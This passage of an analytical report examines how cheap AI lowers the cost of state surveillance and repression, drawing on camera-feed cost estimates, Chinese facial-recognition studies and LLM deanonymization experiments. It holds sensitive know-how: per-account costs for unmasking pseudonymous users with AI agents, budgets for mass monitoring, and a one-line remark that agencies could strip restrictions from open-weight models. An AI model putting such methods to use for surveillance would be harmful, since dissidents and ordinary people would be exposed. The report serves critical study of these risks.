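People would cost far more than AI for this job. Suppose one guard can follow 20 screens at once. Watching those screens around the clock takes 4.2 guards working 40-hour weeks, so 100 million cameras would need 21 million guards. At $50,000 each, they would cost more than $1 trillion a year, over 30 times Patel's figure. For the price of his system, a government could hire only 315,000 analysts at $100,000 each, about one for every 1,080 Americans.

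Patel's result is a simple product of four numbers, so it moves in proportion to each of them.

| Assumptions | Per camera per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| One frame per second | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| One frame per minute | $53 | $5.3 billion |
| $1 per million tokens | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| 1 cent per million tokens | $32 | $3.2 billion |
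| A tenth of the cameras | $315 | $3.2 billion |
| One frame per second, 1% of the cameras | $3,154 | $3.2 billion |

The frame rate is the most doubtful assumption. In the ten seconds between frames, a person walks about 14 metres and a car in a city can travel more than 100, so either could cross a camera's view without appearing in any frame. Patel's system would be good at noticing that a crowd had gathered but poor at following someone through it. Following people closely might take a frame every second, which would cost ten times as much.

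However, a ruler doesn't need to monitor every camera, since most point at car parks, stockrooms and front doors. A government worried about protest could start with 10,000 cameras around the squares, stations and ministries of its capital. Reading their footage at one frame per second would cost about $32 million a year, or about $3 million at Patel's slower rate. Simple motion detectors could cut this further by discarding frames in which nothing happens. Many governments could already afford a system of this size.

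### How fast could the price fall?

Patel assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. His $30 billion figure would fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He suggests that by 2030 the government might spend less to understand what is happening in every corner of the country than to remodel the White House.

More recent evidence points to an even faster fall, at least for some tasks. In a study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Roodman (2026, *The plunging price of thought*) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That price has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold per year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a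 question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

However, the 13-fold figure is an average, and the decline slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold per year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Patel starts from the price of a cheap open-weight model, so the slower rate may suit his estimate better.

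| Yearly fall in price | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | $6.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $65 million |
| 10-fold (Patel) | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's average) | $2.4 billion | $186 million | $1.1 million |

The value in the bottom right-hand corner is unrealistically low. It implies that analysing a camera's output for a year would cost about one cent, but just sending the pictures to a data centre would cost more than that.

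There are also reasons to doubt that any of these rates applies to video. Epoch AI's benchmarks cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill, and the rates vary even among these. The price fell 16- to 19-fold per year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. On a hard science question, a newer model can save money by reaching the answer in fewer steps. A model that describes a street scene does little reasoning, and most of its expense comes from processing the image. Engineers can reduce that expense with smaller models and more compact image encodings, but falling prices in mathematics don't show how quickly they will.

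Other estimates of the trend vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of five- to tenfold per year, and cites research that found a fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Epoch AI had earlier found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance, and warned that the fastest rates might not last.

Supply could also be an obstacle. Patel's cameras would generate 10 billion tokens every second, too many to buy at the going rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which is fast but well short of 13-fold, and other customers want the same chips.

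Even so, a government doesn't need the newest models or the cooperation of the companies that make them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading ones. Patel expects this to limit what companies can achieve by refusing to help with mass surveillance, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute that prompted his essay. He thinks that by 2028 officials could use an open-weight model that is some way behind the best but still good enough to take notes on a camera feed.

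### What the estimate leaves out

Patel prices only the reading of the frames, but the government would first have to get them. Shops, landlords and householders own most American cameras, so officials would have to buy, request or compel access to millions of separate systems. Many of these store footage on a local disk in incompatible formats. Connecting them would take years of contracts and engineering, and wages for that work don't fall 13-fold a year.

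Officials can get data more easily when companies already hold it in one place. Since the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, police have generally needed a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's past locations from its carrier. So Patel goes too far in saying that Americans have no constitutional protection for information they share with banks, phone carriers or email providers, and that the government can therefore buy and read it in bulk without a warrant. But agencies have bought similar location data from data brokers, and Ball describes how such purchases can tie an anonymous account to a real name if the owner has used the account even once to log in to a delivery service.

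If each frame takes up 100 kilobytes and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the last 30 days of footage from all 100 million cameras would cost about $620 million a year. That is about 2% of the $31.5 billion for analysis. But if the price of analysis fell 13-fold each year while the price of storage stayed the same, storage would be the larger expense within two years. Patel also counts only the tokens a model reads, and developers usually charge several times more per token for those it writes. A short note on every frame might add 10% to the bill, and a detailed one could add 50%.

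Turning a description of a video frame into a useful lead also takes more work. Software has to recognise the same person on different cameras, attach a name and flag behaviour of interest. It will make mistakes, and someone has to deal with the false alarms. Once it has found a real opponent, officers still have to make the arrest.

These other expenses limit the total saving. If interpreting accounts for half of a security service's budget, even free AI can cut it by at most half. But the saving is a poor measure of what a ruler gains. The NSA and London's police had already paid to collect data that nobody had time to examine, so cheap interpretation would make that spending more useful. Rulers may well keep spending the same amount and watch far more people.

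### Putting names to anonymous accounts

The best measurement of how AI changes the cost of a specific surveillance task comes from an experiment on online anonymity. People who post under pseudonyms have mostly been safe because unmasking them took a skilled investigator hours, which was worthwhile only for important targets. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) have removed that protection.

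The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, to avoid unmasking people who wanted to stay hidden. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person based on their posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. In the remaining cases, it usually gave no answer.

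Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Once the failures are included, that works out at roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise their LinkedIn profiles are probably less careful than dissidents, so 67% is likely too high for people with something to fear. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent correctly named 9 of the 33 scientists, apparently got 2 wrong and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand and could not be sure of all of them.

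They also built a system for searching large groups. In one test, it started with 987 known people and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. The system did much worse when it had less information. In a test that used only discussions of films on Reddit, with 90% of its matches correct, it linked two sets of posts by the same person for about 3% of users whose sets had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

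A good investigator would also recognise the clues in all these tests, so Lermen and colleagues describe the change mainly as a fall in cost. If an investigator needed two hours per account, checking a million accounts would take about 1,000 people a full year. The agent could attempt them all for $1 million to $4 million. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block such use, because the individual steps look like ordinary summarising and searching.

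Many governments have simpler ways to identify users of domestic platforms, such as ordering a platform to hand over the phone number behind an account or requiring real names. The technique would help them most against people on foreign platforms that refuse such orders, which exiles and dissidents often use for safety.

### Reading everything people write

Censors have always had too much to read. In 1872 the Tsar's censors let Karl Marx's *Capital* into Russia, reasoning that few people would read it and fewer would understand it. Later regimes relied heavily on fear, punishing a few writers so that the rest, unsure what was banned, would avoid anything close to it.

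There are few reliable figures for what governments now spend on automated censorship, but we can estimate the price of having a model read text. A large newspaper might publish 120,000 words in a day, or about 160,000 tokens, which would take one person nearly seven hours to read. Having GPT-4 read it would have cost about $4.80 at the model's launch price in March 2023. At the price Patel used three years later, it would cost less than 2 cents.

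Checking private messages is a bigger job, but still cheap compared with checking video. In a country of 100 million people who each send 50 messages a day, checking every message would cost $100,000 a day, or about 37 cents per person per year. This assumes a price of 10 cents per million tokens and 200 tokens per message, so that the model can also read the rules and some of the conversation. If human censors spent five seconds on each message, nearly 900,000 of them would have to be on duty every day.

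This sum holds only if the government can see the messages, which end-to-end encryption prevents unless the checking happens on the phone itself. It also covers only the first reading, not appeals, maintenance or the officials who decide what to forbid. Those officials would have to keep up with each new scandal and the code words people invent to discuss it.

Censors can tolerate a lot of error, because people still learn to stay away from politics when a filter blocks harmless messages. But too much blocking disrupts business, annoys people who had no interest in politics, and may push conversations onto channels the government finds harder to read.

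## What has cheaper surveillance done to political repression so far?

To learn how rulers have used cheaper surveillance, economists and political scientists have compared places that installed new surveillance systems with places that had not. Most of this research covers technology older than large language models: police databases in the early 2000s, networked street cameras from about 2008, and facial recognition in the 2010s. Identifying people also became much cheaper in those years, so the research is a fair test of the claim that cheaper surveillance leads to more repression, but it can't show what happens once software also reads everyone's messages.

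### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chinese local governments publish many of their purchases. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches police contracts for facial recognition with 9,267 episodes of local unrest that news media reported between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

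It is harder to tell whether the software then reduced unrest. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When people are already protesting elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain helps determine whether unrest also breaks out in a prefecture, and police can't choose the weather. The researchers compared how much unrest the same protest-friendly weather produced in prefectures with more or less facial recognition.

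The weather's effect shrank by about a quarter for each extra standard deviation of facial recognition that police had already bought, and by about half where they had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought also made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that technologically advanced places simply have less unrest.

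The size of the effect is uncertain, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to about a half. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The weather was random, but the purchases were not, so other measures police took at the same time could explain part of the result. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

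Their main analysis also leaves out provincial government contracts, which make up almost 40% of the contracts in Xinjiang. The authorities there have combined biometric records, phone tracking and automated risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) calls the scale of this monitoring previously unimaginable. A study of ordinary prefectures may therefore understate what the technology can do when a government pairs it with mass detention.

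*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, supports the distinction between cameras and software with much more detailed data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-level photographs, then compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved slightly further away. This makes sense if people mainly respond to cameras by gathering elsewhere, while police use facial recognition to find organisers beforehand. However, the city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition probably also do other things to prevent protest.

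### More arrests, less welfare

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that people hide their opinions from a government that punishes dissent, so the ruler can't easily tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. Clinics, pensions and help for farmers can keep most of the merely dissatisfied from protesting, but they cost a lot because everyone receives them. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them becomes the cheaper option.

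Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, which China's police ministry introduced in some counties before others. Its early phase linked databases of residents to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests in counties that had a system with changes in counties that did not yet have one, a method called difference-in-differences.

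After the early phase, security spending grew about 12% more in counties that had the system. Two other methods, which adjust differently for existing differences between counties, gave 4% and 7%. After the cameras arrived, the number of recorded political prisoners nearly doubled. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly there than elsewhere. The shortfall in public benefits was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so counties weren't just moving money to the police.

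The doubling starts from a very low base. The average county had 0.13 new political prisoners on record per year, and the cameras added about 0.1. Across the 660 counties in the camera pilot, that comes to roughly 60 more people a year. The true number is almost certainly higher, because the records come from human rights groups, which don't hear of every case.

By 2017, the gap in arrests between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most active dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The other counties may also have installed their own cameras by then.

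### Do digital dictatorships last longer?

Fewer protests in one city don't necessarily keep a national government in power. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. It measures digital repression with an index built from six expert ratings of how far each government monitors, censors or shuts down social media, filters or shuts down the internet, and promotes social media platforms it controls.

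When a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. Governments that increased their digital repression also tended to increase torture and political killings, rather than replace them with digital tools. Frantz and colleagues think that better information lets security forces choose their victims more precisely. In Egypt, for example, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and as a result had arrested at least 33 opposition figures by 2019.

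The results for survival are weaker. Dictatorships that scored one unit higher on digital repression were 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, about a third below the baseline of 3.7%, but this result is not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When a particular dictatorship increased its digital repression, its chance of survival barely changed. Only 41 regimes fell during the period, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

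Fear can reduce opposition even when police arrest nobody. Karpa's *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026) tested this in a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. A randomly chosen group read a reminder that the government might see what they did online. The reminder made people about three percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else. A promise of encryption had no measurable effect. The overall effect is small, but everyone in the survey already lived with heavy surveillance, so the experiment could measure only the added effect of a reminder.

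### How the tools have spread

*The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a report by Feldstein and Joshi (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses a newer index to count 86 countries above the mean level of digital repression in 2021 and 91 in 2025. The average score rose from 0.12 to 0.16. Scores increased in China, Russia and Myanmar, and also in countries that had historically scored low, such as the United States, Argentina and Italy.

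The index combines surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. A government could raise its score without AI by ordering phone companies to cut off the internet for a week. Feldstein and Joshi attribute much of the rise to AI, and point out that falling inference costs have made it affordable for governments with fewer resources. They may be right, but a combined score can't confirm it. Wars, coups and changes of government also affected many countries in those years. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need separate figures for each tool, and figures for similar governments that had not adopted AI.

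Using trade data, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technology. The imports coincide with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. However, a government that is already becoming more repressive has good reason to buy surveillance equipment, so the purchases may be a result of the decline.

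Repression at home also seems to help Chinese companies sell abroad. *AI-tocracy* found that companies that won a police contract after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. They also released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49%.

Eleven African governments have spent $2 billion on AI surveillance. African Arguments attributes more than $470 million of that to Nigeria, $456 million to Mauritius and $219 million to Kenya. Chinese firms and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment. Nigeria spent about $2 per person and Mauritius about $360, so a large contract doesn't necessarily mean dense coverage. The totals also don't show how often police use the systems against political opponents rather than ordinary criminals.

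The effect of surveillance technology on repression seems to depend on which government buys it. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* describes research by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, who found that technology from the Chinese company Huawei increased digital repression in autocracies but generally not in democracies. Among democracies, those whose leaders had weakened courts and civil society were more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media, and India is a prominent example.

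Russia's most widespread surveillance export is SORM, an older system that doesn't depend on AI. It gives security services direct access to phone and internet traffic, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and other former Soviet states have versions of it.

Other governments can now buy major parts of the surveillance system that China took decades to build. Carrozza and colleagues expect these exports to matter most in countries where democracy is already weakening.

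### The people behind the cameras

A ready-made surveillance system doesn't include informants. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's government relies more on the Communist Party's human network for control than on facial recognition and GPS tracking. Pei has estimated from local governments' figures that 0.73% to 1.1% of the population serve as informants, close to the share in East Germany. Carrozza and colleagues also stress the role of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations.

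Stopping people before they act, which Pei calls "preventive repression", takes local knowledge and people to act on it. When the Golden Shield system flagged a ticket to Beijing, an officer still had to intercept the traveller. Some of the effects researchers have measured in China may therefore depend on having these people in place, and a government without them might get much less from the same equipment.

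### Protests that surveillance did not prevent

China's government has faced large protests despite having both the network and the technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a phone-based system gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over a banking scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that arbitrary restrictions like this fed the anger behind that November's protests, in which people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose lockdowns and, in some cases, the political system.

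These "White Paper" protests had little central organisation, so police could not stop them by arresting a few leaders in advance. On 7 December the government announced that it was broadly relaxing its COVID rules, partly because of economic strain. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

Smaller protests continue, many of them over unpaid wages, land seizures or pollution. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which counts such incidents and has recorded a continuing rise. The project began only in 2022, so its figures can't show what happened when police first adopted facial recognition. The rise is also compatible with *AI-tocracy*, which compares prefectures. Unrest could grow across the country even if facial recognition holds it down in the prefectures where the technology is most common.

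In Iran, surveillance failed more completely. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke its rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking the rules. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll, though uncertain, may have exceeded 30,000.

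Early arrests are supposed to make killing on this scale unnecessary. Anastasopoulos and Lian blame such failures partly on an unavoidable choice between missing opponents and accusing innocent people. The Iranian government still stayed in power because enough of its forces were willing to shoot.

Elsewhere, digital control has provoked the opposition it was meant to contain. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked most major social media platforms, setting off protests that forced the prime minister to resign within days.

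### Surveillance in democracies

Police and intelligence services in democracies use many of the same tools. The table separates what officials have done since 2025 from what critics fear will come next.

| Country | What has happened | What critics fear |
|---|---|---|
| United States: visas | Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search student visa holders' social media for apparent support for Hamas | Officials will search citizens' posts in the same way |
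| United States: immigration | Agents identify people in the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that recognises faces | Agents will use the app to compile lists of protesters |
| Hungary | In March 2025, parliament effectively banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended | Governments will do the same to any march they dislike |
| Italy | In June 2025, a parliamentary committee confirmed that intelligence services had used spyware on activists who rescue migrants at sea | The state also targeted journalists, after researchers found the same spyware on their phones |
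| Britain | London's police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 after cameras matched faces to a watch list | Police will add peaceful protesters to the list |

The American visa case shows how hard it can be to tell what AI contributed. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. At the trial that July, an immigration official had testified that most of the names his analysts examined came from Canary Mission, a website where activists list critics of Israel. That list may have mattered more than any AI search.

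More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June 2025 despite the threat of facial recognition, and police later said they would not penalise those who had attended. Hungarian voters removed the government at the next election, a result that Feldstein and Joshi attribute partly to reporting on corruption and to new channels outside state-controlled media.

European courts have also set limits on surveillance. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, whom Russian police had identified through the Moscow metro's cameras after he protested alone. Russia no longer recognises the court, but the judgment is a precedent for countries that do.

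However, rulings and elections don't remove the equipment. Carrozza and colleagues warn that a facial-recognition network is hard to dismantle once officials have connected it to national identity databases, even after the government that bought it has lost power.

### More repression, cheaper repression or a new form?

The evidence most strongly suggests that cheaper surveillance has changed how governments repress people. Chinese authorities with better information arrested more individuals, tried to act before protests began, and became less generous to everyone else. There is also some evidence that repression increased overall, since arrests rose in the counties Xu studied and state violence rose alongside digital controls in the dictatorships Frantz and colleagues studied. But these increases are modest or hard to attribute to one technology.

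It is less clear whether repression has become cheaper, because none of these studies measured what police spend to find or stop one opponent. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs, which suggests a saving. Yet security budgets rose in the counties Xu studied, even though the central government paid for most of the Golden Shield system. Both findings could be true if each arrest became cheaper and police responded by making more arrests.

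Preventive repression is also difficult to count. If police quietly warn an organiser and the protest never happens, datasets may record neither the warning nor the protest. Xu points out that governments have a reason to hide most such cases, because admitting how many people oppose them would make them look weak.

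## Why might AI fail to find a ruler's opponents?

To stop a protest before it starts, police have to know who would organise it. Facial recognition can help them find a suspect whose photograph they already have. Finding opponents they have never heard of is harder, because most people's messages and movements reveal little about what they will do next. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can find known suspects but argue that it will remain unreliable at identifying unknown opponents, however advanced it becomes.

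### The calibration dilemma

Software that looks for unknown opponents rates how suspicious each person is, and someone has to decide how high a rating is enough for police to act. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, a trade-off that Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "calibration dilemma". False alarms waste officers' time and anger innocent people, while opponents the software misses can keep organising.

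The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. The *base rate* is the share of a population that has the trait a test looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine software that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. Suppose it is 99% accurate both ways, so it flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else:

- Real threats flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- Innocent people flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000.

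Although the software judged 99% of the population correctly, only about one in every 1,000 people it flagged is a real threat.

Police can improve these odds by scanning fewer people. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, a scholar of Chinese censorship at the University of California, San Diego, told Truex that the Chinese authorities collect data especially on people with a history of dissent and try to predict when they will act. If all ten threats were among 1,000 known activists, the same software would flag about ten threats and ten other people, so about half of its alarms would be correct. But it would miss any opponent who had no record.

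### Can better AI escape the dilemma?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that more computing power can't change this arithmetic, but that is true only if the error rate stays the same. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million, instead of one in a hundred, it would produce about one false alarm in their example. Police would struggle to confirm this accuracy, though, because once they arrest someone in advance, they can't find out what that person would have done.

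A government could also check each flagged person again. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human reviewers would create a backlog, but AI could do much of this work cheaply. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to unmask an online account. At that price, a second look at 10,000 people would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

The table extends the example to repeated tests, keeping only the people whom every test flags. This calculation is new and does not come from Anastasopoulos and Lian. The third column assumes that the tests' errors are independent, meaning that one test's mistake about a person doesn't make the next test more likely to repeat it. The last column uses measured correlations between the errors of different AI models.

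| Tests, each 99% accurate | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged, independent errors | Innocent people still flagged, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | About 9.8 | 100 | 2,700 to 3,700 |
| Three | About 9.7 | 1 | Unknown, but probably far more than 1 |

If three cheap tests made independent errors, they would nearly solve the problem, because about nine in ten of the people still on the list would be real threats.

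But errors are rarely independent. A novelist writing about a coup might read about past uprisings, email exiled politicians and ask a retired officer how soldiers would seize a television station. A model that reads her messages might flag her, and a second model reading them would probably do the same, because the evidence itself is misleading.

Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

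Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' error rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is zero, only the first term remains, which gives the 100 false alarms in the table. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on factual claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At error rates of 1%, the formula gives about 3,700 false alarms per million people for models from the same family and about 2,700 for models from different families.

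A second test would therefore remove roughly two-thirds of the false alarms instead of 99% of them. The models in these experiments were wrong far more than 1% of the time, and they were judging factual claims, so the correlation could be quite different for political screening.

Adding more models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time on a test of legal knowledge, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

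A government would probably learn more by checking a name against different evidence, such as travel records, than by running another model on the same messages. Those records might show that the novelist had never met any of the exiles. So better AI and more data can make the dilemma much less severe for a ruler, even if they can't remove it.

### Rulers who can live with false alarms

A ruler may also care little about accuracy. In the original example, the software flags about 1,000 innocent people for each real threat. Acting on every alarm is still worthwhile if missing one opponent would hurt the ruler more than mistreating 1,000 innocent people. This is much less likely to be true if police imprison everyone on the list than if they only make a threatening phone call or block the sale of a train ticket. Pan argues that Chinese officials' incentives lead them to tolerate many false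 positives to avoid any false negatives, even if the result is mass internment.

Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people learn from false alarms that obedience won't keep them safe, but their own example suggests otherwise. Nearly everyone the software flags is innocent, but it flags 99% of opponents and only 1% of everyone else, so a citizen is still far safer obeying.

Inaccurate software can also scare people out of opposing a ruler, as long as they believe it is accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail as people see the system make mistakes, and cite research showing that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err. But people who stop trusting an algorithm may still fear the police who act on its results.

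### What China's health codes show

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of the dilemma is China's COVID-19 health code, which used fixed cutoffs to assign its colours. Some people received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In March 2020 the Chinese news site Jiemian reported that errors in mobile location data had sent users into quarantine.

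Officials in Henan reportedly turned the bank customers' health codes red on purpose. A more accurate health code would have protected people from location errors, but it would not have stopped officials from misusing the system.

The government then abruptly relaxed its rules after years of strict control, a shift Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash". They expect this to recur because local officials whose careers depend on preventing unrest have reason to target too many people, and the central government steps in only once people are angry.

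The health code is good evidence that widespread controls can provoke a backlash, but weaker evidence about software that looks for dissidents. It screened for infection, and the lockdowns it helped enforce disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. Pan thinks this widespread disruption is why the 2022 backlash was so strong. She doubts people would react the same way if false alarms affected only a few of them, or if most people thought the cameras had reduced street crime. Roberts adds that more accurate surveillance could provoke less anger and so be easier to sustain.

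### The Digital Dictator's Dilemma

As Xu pointed out, people hide their opinions from a government that punishes dissent, so opponents may not leave the signs that the example assumed software could find. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that machine learning could solve this problem for dictators by inferring what people want from vast amounts of data. The political scientist Henry Farrell disagrees in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). He argues that data from a frightened population is a poor guide to what people believe, and that a machine trained on it will miss what the data leaves out.

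Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, tested the idea that the more a government represses people, the less useful information their posts contain, and the worse AI trained on those posts will perform. He called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*

Yang began with 10 million Chinese social media posts. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, they came from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, so he could treat them as fairly frank. He identified the politically sensitive posts with a model that a Chinese company used for censorship. He could then simulate a population that hid more of its opinions and measure how well AI would censor after learning from the remaining posts.

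The AI became less accurate as repression increased. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views and wrote things unlike anything in its training data. A crisis is also when a ruler most needs censorship to work. Training the AI on more posts from the same censored source barely helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users had less to fear, improved accuracy significantly, but the AI still did much worse than it would have with uncensored data from China. Dictatorships may therefore depend on free speech elsewhere for their own censorship to work.

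Yang's experiment measured how well AI recognises forbidden posts, which is related to finding opponents but easier. The experiment also dates from 2023 or earlier, and newer language models need much less local data. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) already warned that a language model could learn to identify political dissent from a few examples. A censor can now describe a new topic in a sentence and tell a model to look for it.

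However, general-purpose models also have gaps. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with tools trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two sets had learned very different associations with words such as "democracy". Baidu Baike is also much larger, with over 27 million entries compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to Yang (2024) in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*.

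Developers in China also train or program their models to avoid political subjects. Roberts found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A security agency could probably get around these restrictions by modifying an open-weight model, but it could not as easily add knowledge the model had never learned.

Censors can respond quickly to something new. In September 2025, during a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how discussion of the exchange rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One man sent a colleague a joke about immortality on the messaging app WeChat. It vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Earlier censored data could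 not have contained this exact scandal, but once officials knew what to block, they could block it even in private messages.

Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, says that AI does the first scan but human reviewers decide ambiguous cases. Leaked documents on China's exported censorship systems show that analysts also adjust how sensitive the software is. Partly because people still do this work, Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced what China spends on public security.

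### Does other data escape the problem?

Yang's evidence comes from public posts, where people expect the government to be reading. Private messages should be franker, but only while people believe they are private. If a censor blocks a joke that someone sends to a friend, both people have reason to be more careful. Rulers may therefore learn more by reading messages quietly than by censoring them. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a compromise in China, where the state makes some information slow or difficult to reach instead of banning it openly. This keeps the internet useful for monitoring people while making it harder for them to organise.

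Purchases and location data are harder to fake, since people have to travel to work and buy food whatever they think of the government. A phone's movements can show that someone attended a protest or often visits a known activist. Using this data partly avoids Yang's problem, because the police don't need the person to express an opinion.

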